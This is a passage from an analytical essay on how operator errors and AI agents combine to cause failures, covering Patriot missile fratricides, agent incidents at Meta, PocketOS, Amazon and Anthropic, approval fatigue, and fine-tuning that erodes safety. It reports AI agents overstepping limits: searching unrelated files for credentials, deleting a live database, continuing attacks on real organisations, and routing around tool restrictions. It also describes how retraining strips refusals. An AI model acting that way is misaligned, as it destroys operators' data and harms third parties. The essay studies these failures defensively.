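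Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower and more crowded airspace, where misidentification is much more likely, and the Army originally told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, the Army became complacent, then used less experienced crews and trained them less. In 1992 he warned of the dangers in an unpublished paper, but it had no effect.

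The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry called the crew fully trained, but noted that their training had focused on generic threats and not on false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. The crew were therefore under-trained for the situation they faced, even though they met the Army's standard.

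Better training alone might not have saved the Tornado. The inquiry concluded that the equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had a fault its crew didn't know about. It also found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider airspace. Even a sceptical crew would have had little information to check the warning against.

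Commanders then put the launchers on standby, apparently so they could take a second look before Patriot fired. Later, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. A tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F-18.

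Hawley writes that the director either didn't know what the order would do or forgot in the heat of the moment. In Reason's terms, the error was either a mistake or a lapse. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unwarranted and showed hindsight bias, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

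The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, agreed that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation was suitable for a heavy missile attack but a poor match for this war. Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The some 60 Patriot units deployed could have detected friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could kill someone.

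The board nevertheless considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with at least eight of the nine engagements succeeding. Trusting the system was usually right, which presumably made it harder for crews to notice when it was wrong.

### An engineer follows an agent's advice

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta acted on faulty advice from an AI agent, and for almost two hours employees could see sensitive company and user data they weren't authorised to view. The Information first reported the incident, citing an internal incident report. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

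The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) adds that the answer was meant only for the person who requested it. Another employee acted on the inaccurate answer. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said no user data had been mishandled.

The agent posted the answer itself, so the person who had requested it had one less chance to catch the error. A disclaimer identified the author as a bot, and Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said the employee interacting with it was fully aware of this. But a general disclaimer doesn't warn readers that a particular answer is wrong, which was the purpose of the traffic light in Qazi's 2026 trial.

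Clayton also said that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks". This may be true. Knowing better depends on training, but a company can require other checks regardless of what its engineers know.

### Whether better training is enough

Some of this evidence suggests that people over-rely on AI because their training is inadequate. Patriot crews had little practice in recognising false alarms, and Hawley says their training relied too much on rote drills. He recommends hands-on training with "tough cases" that extend operators' skill and understanding of the system. In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones did.

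Others hold that people are bad at monitoring a mostly reliable system for long periods, however much training they have. Hawley comes close to this view. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system, and thinks reliable supervision is in many respects unreasonable to expect. Staying alert for hours while nothing happens is hard mental work. Operators with little to do also lose track of the situation, so they are slower to notice a problem and take back control. He expects the same of drivers of self-driving cars. Simulators offer some practice, but the extreme situations in which people most need to step in are difficult to simulate.

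The evidence from after 2003 fits both views. The Army added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question Patriot's classifications. The same kinds of error still occurred in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script. But Hawley also reports that the Army didn't make the training much longer and moved people to other jobs before they became proficient, so it never tried the thorough training he recommends. He notes that some organisations, such as air traffic control facilities and nuclear submarines, maintain high performance in unpredictable conditions, although their staff arguably have more to do than watch a machine.

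The experiments with doctors can't settle the question because they didn't test what happens when AI errors are rare. In Qazi's 2025 trial, the physicians who received wrong advice got it in half of their cases, and in Dratsch's experiment the advice was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms. If people pay less attention when errors are rare, d will be lower in ordinary use than in these studies. But doctors may also be more careful with a real patient than with a written case, which would raise d.

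Training seems more likely to help a radiologist who has to judge every image than a missile crew waiting for a rare failure. It can teach the crew what a false alarm looks like and how to abort a launch, but it probably can't keep them alert all night. Changing the crew's job looks more promising. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more involvement and control, which it said would require new software and displays as well as new training. This has limits, because people can't keep up with a large missile attack. Hawley warns that operators who distrust the automation and supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed.

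*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, argues that developers should involve operators much earlier, while the design can still be changed. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Its software tracked missiles less precisely after running for a long time without a restart. Technical specialists knew about the fault and had developed a fix, but didn't prioritize it because they doubted that operators would leave the computer on for so long.

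## Mistakes in permissions, settings and retraining

A vague request usually affects one task, but an error in setting up an AI system can have no effect for months and then affect every session until someone corrects it.

Suppose an administrator connects the office worker's agent to the shared drive so that it can file new invoices, but he ticks "full access", which includes deletion. Nothing goes wrong for months because nobody asks for anything the agent could interpret as a deletion. Then the office worker tells it to clear out the old invoices, which it could take as an instruction to delete them. If the administrator had let the agent only add and move files, the same request would at worst have put some invoices in the wrong folder.

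Trial runs often miss rare errors. If each session independently has a 0.1% chance of triggering an error, the chance that at least one of n sessions triggers it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 1% after 10 sessions and 63% after 1,000.

A permission allows a person or program to do something in a system, such as read a folder or delete a database. A credential proves to the system who is making a request, and so determines which permissions apply. Credentials include passwords and tokens, which are strings of characters that programs use instead of passwords. A test environment (or "staging") is a copy of a service where developers can try changes. Customers use the live environment (or "production").

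### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database with a single call to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted it, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

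The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He says the agent was doing a routine task in the test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete live data.

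Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately, without asking for confirmation. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway published its own account, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It supports Crane's account of the main events but differs on some details.

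| | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every Railway token had unlimited powers | Narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account |
| Confirmation | None | None for this kind of request, although deletions made on the website could be undone for 48 hours |
| Backups | On the same volume, so the deletion removed them too | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also kept off-site copies for disasters |
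| Recovery | No answer from Railway after 30 hours, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup | Railway later recovered all the data |

Crane's account is the only source for the routine task, the credential mismatch, the token's purpose and the safety rules PocketOS had given the agent. Railway agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but it may be relying on Crane for that. Press coverage adds little independent support, because reports such as Raj's *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds* and ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quote Crane's post.

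Crane also reported the agent's "confession". When he asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is plausible, but a language model can write a convincing explanation afterwards whether or not it describes what caused the action.

On either account, PocketOS made two set-up errors. It left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and it had no recent backup of its own outside Railway. The first looks like a mistake in Reason's sense, because the company's plan depended on a false belief about what the token could do. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. An agent can also get excessive access by inheriting a person's permissions, as happened in the disputed outage involving Amazon's Kiro.

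Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs, and it now also delays the deletion of backups. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway's post appears to admit some fault.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case from the company's internal incident log, in which an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching files for other tokens. An operator who stores a powerful token for one purpose therefore can't assume that an agent will ignore it during a different task.

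A backup on a separate system can fail too, and nobody may notice until they need it. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relayed a claim from the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige* from a production server. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and denied this. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 found that human error had caused the deletion and no AI was involved.

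The case therefore isn't good evidence about agents. But TV4's programme director said a backup had failed, so the editors had to recut the season from raw footage and the premiere moved to 2027. Restoring a file from the backup as a test might have revealed the fault while the original still existed.

### Why people approve requests without reading them

Many agents ask for approval before they run a command or change a file, so the operator can stop an action that the agent's permissions would otherwise allow. But most requests are harmless, so an operator who reads each one carefully will nearly always find nothing wrong, and every request interrupts their work. This helps explain the approval fatigue that Zhong and colleagues describe.

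Anthropic reported in its article on building auto mode that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its August 2026 article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, since a perfectly attentive person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was safe.

Anthropic therefore tested how people respond to a request they should refuse. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

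Fatigue can explain only part of this, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may not have understood what the command would do, and others may not have cared much because they weren't working on their own projects. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between people, if the testers who reached 50 prompts tended to be those who clicked quickly.

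The design of the approval prompt probably matters too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval systems of different agents. Some show only "Allow this action?", so the user has to guess. Others show the raw command, which technical users can judge but most other people can't. An office worker may therefore read every prompt and still approve a disastrous action.

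Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual actions. They may often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because it is dangerous. Still, the difference suggests that people don't approve everything by reflex.

People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study. An unofficial summary on the site jc-aiwiki puts the figure at over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, and reports that the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%.

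Experienced users may therefore be moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, which could be a sensible use of their attention. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving rather than growing trust. People who like the product are also more likely to reach 750 sessions, so the figures don't show that experience itself causes the change.

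When users turn off permission prompts, one careless decision can become a lasting set-up error, because it applies to later commands they didn't foresee as well as the one in front of them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

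Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second model check the agent's riskier actions and block those it considers dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment with testers, but it is weaker where the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic had earlier tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

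For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change. The agent tries to overwrite the project's shared history, and the checking model treats the request as permission. A careful operator would know she hadn't meant to allow this. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, although its own experiment suggests that few people review prompts carefully.

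Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect different kinds of work. Another model graded the harm, and its errors could also have affected the result.

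### Experts make set-up errors too

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were supposed to attack fictional targets in a sealed environment. The models were instructed that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

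Anthropic develops these models, but in this case its staff and Irregular's were also operating them, and both had technical expertise. Each apparently was wrong about what the other had set up. Testing the connection before the first run would probably have corrected the mistake, though training in cybersecurity might not have. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet and monitoring the tests as they ran could have revealed the problem sooner.

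The error went unnoticed for about three months. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic only began looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that six had led to break-ins. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins.

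OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a previously unknown software vulnerability, so their environment might have looked correctly configured to anyone who inspected it. Anthropic's models instead used a connection that was already open, and a correct configuration should have prevented those incidents.

Even so, the configuration wasn't the only cause at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the system it had reached as real and continued anyway, while a newer internal model stopped once it identified its target as real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, but warns that three cases can't show whether newer models reliably behave better. The models also ran without the monitoring and filters that protect the public versions, because the tests were meant to measure what they could do unaided. A single wrong setting can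 therefore do more harm when operators have deliberately switched off other protections.

### Harmless data can weaken safeguards

Operators can also change the model itself. In fine-tuning, a common form of retraining, they train a finished model further on their own examples. An insurance company might fine-tune a chatbot to answer in the company's style. The developer has already trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the company may assume that examples concerning only insurance won't affect this.

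Retraining a model on ordinary data can make it more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues retrained two models on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the models a set of harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the responses. Retraining raised the share of responses with the worst rating from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for the smallest chat version of Llama 2.

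The researchers suggested two explanations. The model may partly forget its earlier safety training as it learns the new material, or examples in which the assistant always obeys may teach it to comply more generally. An operator could easily miss either effect, because the retrained model may do its intended job better than before.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training mainly changed the first few words of a reply in the models studied. A model that began with a refusal usually continued to refuse, but one made to begin differently often went on to comply. Retraining can shift those first few words, which helps explain how it can weaken a model's safeguards. Limiting how far retraining could change those words preserved more of the model's safety, which suggests that operators can sometimes customise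 a model and keep its safeguards.

Retraining a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave disturbing answers to some questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates of up to 50% in the models tested.

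Unlike Alpaca, this data was harmful, and nearly every example contained a flaw. A company that retrains a coding assistant on its own programs would normally have a much lower share of flawed examples, so it shouldn't expect as large an effect. The broad effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments, and newer ones may be more or less vulnerable. The experiments are better evidence that retraining can damage safeguards than of how much it will damage a particular model's safeguards in late 2026.

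### Wrong labels and misleading feedback

Operators can also corrupt training data by accident. Suppose the office worker's company trains a model to separate current invoices from drafts, using labels added by its staff. A few random mistakes by tired employees may partly cancel out, but if everyone wrongly believes that one supplier's invoices are drafts, the model will learn that rule and apply it to every new invoice from that supplier. Checking the model against more labels from the same staff won't reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same error.

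Training a model on wrong answers in one area can also make it misbehave in others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI retrained models on incorrect advice in areas such as health and car maintenance, and found broad misbehaviour similar to that caused by training on insecure code. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it. However, an operator who doesn't know that the advice is wrong has no reason to attempt this repair.

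Honest feedback from users can still make a model behave worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this had weakened the signal that previously kept flattery in check.

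Users gave those ratings to show which answers they liked, and OpenAI decided how to use them, so it would be unfair to call the ratings operator errors. A company that retrains a model on its own staff's ratings makes that decision itself, and could make the same mistake without OpenAI's ability to detect it.

### Comparing the remedies

Different remedies interrupt a failure at different points, so each leaves a different kind of error uncorrected.

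| Remedy | When it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Before the agent can act | Harm within the area it may access |
| Confirmation | When the agent tries to act | Someone approves a dangerous request |
| Undo | After the agent has acted | Secrets leak, or nobody notices the damage in time |
| Safety re-testing | After retraining, before people use the model | The tests miss the fault |

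Narrow permissions don't depend on anyone paying attention at the critical moment. A token restricted to PocketOS's test environment could not have deleted its live database. Abdelwahab describes Railway's narrower tokens as limited to a workspace, a project or an environment. But if PocketOS needed a token to manage live domains, one restricted to the live environment might have been able to delete live data. Crane wants companies to offer tokens that are also restricted by type of operation, so that a token for managing domains can do nothing else.

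Restrictions are also harder to enforce on an agent than on a conventional program. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies a request. A user who refuses to let an agent read a password file may not want it to use the password at all, but the agent treats the refusal as applying only to that file. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, agents could use general-purpose commands to get around restrictions on their built-in tools. A sandbox, which confines an agent to certain files and connections, is more robust, but it can block legitimate work. Repeated offers to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox lead some users to disable it entirely.

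Asking a person to confirm the deletion might have saved PocketOS's data. Crane proposes that someone should have to type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email, so that an agent can't complete the step itself. People would probably pay more attention to a rare request than to the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon. But requiring confirmation would also interrupt automated programs that legitimately delete data. Railway chose to delay deletions instead, which lets those programs continue.

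Undo can reverse damage that nobody foresaw. Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command changed. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%), and users had to make fewer decisions.

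The copy must be somewhere the agent can't reach. TechRadar reports that the agent that deleted 48,218 files also destroyed parts of the project's version history, which was stored in the same place. A delay works only if somebody notices the damage before the delay ends. In 10% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed the harm, the users noticed it only later. A delay also doesn't help once an attacker has read a password. Undo therefore works much better for deletions than for leaks, where narrow permissions offer more protection.

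*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval prompts also show whether an action is reversible. The operator could then skim the prompts for actions she can undo and read the others carefully. This would work only if that information is correct. PocketOS's agent, by its own later account, assumed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, so the information would have to come from Railway rather than the agent.

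None of these measures restores safeguards that a model has lost in retraining. To detect such a loss, the operator has to compare the model's responses to harmful requests before and after retraining, and repeat the comparison whenever the training data changes. The comparison can miss a problem if it doesn't test the relevant behaviour. The OpenAI update that produced a flattering model passed the company's usual tests, which didn't include a specific check for flattery.

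The test also needs enough requests to catch rare failures. If a retrained model complies with 1% of harmful requests, a test of 100 has a 37% chance of finding no failures. With 300 requests, the chance falls to about 5%. A small company may not have 300 suitable requests or anyone qualified to judge the responses, so it will probably depend on the model's developer to provide the test.

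## What counts as a user-induced failure

PocketOS left a powerful token where its agent could find it, so an investigator could reasonably write "user error" in a report on the deleted database. But the label could be an answer to any of these questions:

- Contribution: would the harm have happened without something the operator did or failed to do?
- Foreseeability: could the maker have predicted that operators would do it?
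- Scoring: should the failure count against the system when someone measures its reliability or decides whether to use it?

"User error" usually means only that a user's action contributed to the failure. Readers can easily take it to mean that nobody could have expected the action and that the system is sound.

In the invoice case, the office worker's vague request contributed to the deletion, and the request was foreseeable because people write vague requests every day. Whether the deletion should count against the agent depends on why someone is counting failures. Her employer should include it when estimating how many files the company will lose next year. An engineer checking whether the agent's delete command works correctly can leave it out.

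### Definitions from medical-device standards

Medical-device engineers have separate terms for some of these distinctions. The usability standard IEC 62366-1, published as IEC's *Medical devices* (2015), covers the design of a device's controls, displays and instructions. Its main terms are:

- Normal use is operation according to the instructions, or according to generally accepted practice if the device comes without instructions.
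- A use error is anything a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected.
- Correct use is normal use without a use error.
- Abnormal use is a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer has no further reasonable way of controlling through the interface. Examples include sabotage and reckless use.

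IEC 62366-1 includes errors in normal use because it requires manufacturers to assess and reduce the risks of normal use, but not those of abnormal use. If errors fell outside normal use, a manufacturer could ignore a nurse who misreads a display, on the grounds that she hadn't followed the instructions. People who are trying to follow instructions still misread displays, and a manufacturer can often make the display clearer. The standard also notes that use errors can result from a mismatch between the user, the interface, the task and the surroundings, which is close to Reason's system approach.

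The risk-management standard ISO 14971, published as ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), uses a broader term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use "in a way not intended by the manufacturer" that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The misuse can be intentional or unintentional, and the user can be a professional or a member of the public. According to BSI's *ISO 14971 改版重點摘要* (2020), a Chinese-language summary by the British standards body, the term covers both use errors and reasonably foreseeable abnormal use.

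Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that marks possible bleeding on brain scans. The instructions tell doctors to read every scan themselves, marked or not. The table shows how the two standards would probably classify four things a doctor might do.

| What the doctor does | IEC 62366-1 | ISO 14971 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every scan and compares her reading with the tool's | Correct use | Intended use |
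| Misreads "not analysed" as "no bleeding found" | Use error, within normal use | Reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| Knows the rule but reads only the marked scans, to save time | Abnormal use, if no reasonable change to the interface would prevent it | Reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| Uses the marks to guide an experimental operation | Abnormal use | Probably not reasonably foreseeable |

Deliberately skipping the unmarked scans can therefore be both abnormal and foreseeable. According to the Johner Institute, which advises medical-device manufacturers, IEC 62366-1 assumes a "good user" who forgets things, gets distracted or misunderstands the device. ISO 14971 also covers a "bad user" who knowingly ignores safety instructions or uses the device without the required training. So a manufacturer following ISO 14971 can't leave under-trained operators out of its risk analysis just because the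 manual requires training.

A manufacturer also can't turn a use error into abnormal use just by adding a warning. IEC 62366-1 ranks safe design first, protective measures second and safety information last. If a manufacturer relies on a warning, it must check that the intended users can perceive and understand it. Only consciously disregarding such a warning is abnormal use.

The distinction between use error and abnormal use matters for the approval prompts that coding agents show, though the software's log would show the same click for both. A user who approves a dangerous command without reading it has probably made a use error. Reading the command, understanding the danger and approving it anyway to finish early is closer to abnormal use.

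AI also makes it harder to tell a use error from a malfunction, which the standard does not count as a use error. An investigator can check an infusion pump against a specification that defines what each button does, but no specification defines which files an agent should delete when someone asks it to clear out "old" invoices. One investigator might therefore blame the request, while another blames the agent.

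### How the military scores failures

A military system may have to achieve a minimum mean time between failures, so testers need a rule for which failures count. The rule is in a document called the failure definition and scoring criteria. The US Army Developmental Test Command's *Test Operations Procedure (TOP) 1-1-030 RAM-D and ILS Analysis* (2008) instructs testers to check that this document defines the possible failures completely and precisely.

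Under *Failure definition*, part of a US military specification for artillery equipment, a malfunction is a failure only if the crew can't fix it within five minutes or isn't authorised to. If the same rule applied to AI agents, a deletion that the operator reversed in two minutes wouldn't count as a failure, but the same deletion would count if the operator didn't know how to reverse it. Training can therefore change the number of failures even when the operator didn't cause the malfunction.

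Testers then assign each incident a "chargeability", the element that primarily caused it. A failure is chargeable to the system if it counts against the system's reliability requirement. In the Army's developmental tests, these are typically failures of the contractor's hardware or software. Testers also report failures caused by operators, maintenance staff, poor manuals or inadequate training, but don't usually count them against the requirement.

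This makes sense if the aim is to find out whether the contractor's equipment works. But it can favor the contractor, because a confusing manual may also be the contractor's fault. IEC 62366-1, by contrast, treats a device's documentation as part of its user interface. Assigning each incident one primary cause also hides cases where the harm required both an operator error and a design fault.

Operational testing examines how a system performs with its real users. The *Operational Suitability Evaluation Handbook* (2022) from OPTEVFOR, the US Navy's operational test force, says testers should report a problem with effectiveness if a system is so cumbersome that people work more slowly or less accurately, or if its documentation is badly written and doesn't support its operation. An error that doesn't count against a system's reliability may therefore still count against its effectiveness.

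Contractors have a strong incentive to argue that a failure was the operator's fault. Suppose a system must average at least 100 hours between failures, and the Army wants 90% confidence that it does. If failures occur at a constant average rate, the US Army Developmental Test Command calls for at least 230 hours of testing with no failures, or 400 hours with one. Reclassifying a single failure as operator error could cut the required testing by 170 hours. This is a good reason to agree on the scoring rule before the test begins.

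### Two figures from the same test

Suppose a system runs for 1,000 hours and fails 10 times, and operators caused 6 of the failures. The mean time between failures is the number of hours divided by the number of failures counted:

all failures: 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 hours

excluding operator-caused failures: 1,000 ÷ 4 = 250 hours

The 100-hour figure is the one to use when deciding whether to deploy the system with operators like these and how much backup to provide. A buyer can use the 250-hour figure to decide whether the contractor has met its specification, and the contractor can use it to decide how much work the equipment still needs.

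If failures occur at a constant average rate, the chance of completing a 24-hour job without one is e^(−24/100), or about 79%, when all failures count. Excluding operator-caused failures raises it to about 91%. A manager who plans with the higher number will be unprepared for more than half of the jobs that fail.

The breakdown also helps an organisation choose between remedies. If better training halved the operator-caused failures, there would be 7 failures in total and the overall average would rise to about 143 hours. If engineers instead halved the other failures, there would be 8 and the average would be 125 hours. Training would be the better investment if the two cost the same. But training would not change the 250-hour figure, so someone who looked only at that figure would conclude that the training had achieved nothing.

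The 250-hour figure also depends more on the investigators' judgement. If one of the six failures attributed to operators was really a software fault, that figure falls to 200 hours, while the overall figure stays at 100. But the overall figure doesn't show what to fix. SARS's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a British manual on reliability and maintainability, lists human error among several causes of failure and says that each needs a different remedy.

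### The Kiro dispute

On 19 February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI coding tools had contributed to at least two outages at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. They said that in mid-December 2025, engineers let the AI agent Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours.

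The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. An unnamed senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and described the outages as small but "entirely foreseeable".

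Amazon responded the next day that the interruption resulted from "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions, and no customers had enquired about the problem. The company said a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual action.

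Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes the company as saying that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, and that users configure which actions it can take.

The second reported outage involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But according to The Decoder, the company also said the second incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", which suggests something may have happened internally.

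After the December outage, Amazon introduced what it called numerous safeguards, including staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The Decoder argues that adding these measures only afterwards is hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem was simply user error. Amazon says it added them because it insists on learning from experience, not because the outage had a big impact. A company can improve its procedures without admitting that the old ones were negligent, but the change shows that peer review was feasible.

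Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* concedes that a person could have made the same error, but points out that no one did in this case. In TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, the software engineer Kyler Middleton questions why anyone had so much access without peer review, whether or not they were using AI. That partly supports Amazon's view that access was the problem, but it puts the responsibility on the company's procedures as well as the engineer.

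Amazon may well be right that the outage required the misconfigured role, but the agent's decision may have been just as necessary, so Amazon's point doesn't justify adding "not AI". A conventional script deletes an environment only if someone has written that step into it, whereas an agent can choose to delete one while trying to solve another problem. TechTarget notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro had deleted a live environment.

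To support its claim of "not AI", Amazon would need to show that engineers with the same permissions and the same problem would have done equal damage about as often. Amazon said it had no evidence that AI tools made more mistakes, but its statement gave no figures.

### A procedure for deciding

An investigator can separate contribution, foreseeability and scoring by going through four steps:

1. Remove the operator's act. Imagine that the operator had done what safe use required and everything else had stayed the same. If the harm would still have happened, the failure wasn't user-induced.
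2. Substitute a trained peer. Imagine someone with the training that safe use assumes, who has the same information, screen and time to decide. If that person would probably have done the same, better training for this operator is unlikely to be enough.
3. Ask whether the act was foreseeable, given how people ordinarily behave and what had already happened with similar systems.
4. Ask whether a feasible safeguard would have stopped the harm. It must have been available at the time and must have allowed ordinary work to continue. The investigator should consider design first, then protective measures, then warnings and training.

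If the operator's act was foreseeable and a feasible safeguard was missing, the failure should count against the system even though the operator contributed. If the act was foreseeable but no safeguard was feasible, the failure should still count in deciding whether to deploy the system, though it isn't evidence of poor design. The case for excluding a failure is strongest when the act was unforeseeable, or when someone deliberately got around every reasonable safeguard.

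In the Tornado shootdown, for example, another Patriot crew trained to the Army's standard might well have fired too. The second step therefore points more to the training standard and equipment than to the individuals.

The Kiro outage was probably user-induced, because the reported deletion couldn't have happened if the agent's role hadn't allowed it to delete the environment. But it's unclear whose error this was. Someone other than the engineer may have configured the role, and the engineer may not have known how broad its permissions were. Leaving the agent to work alone may have been a separate error.

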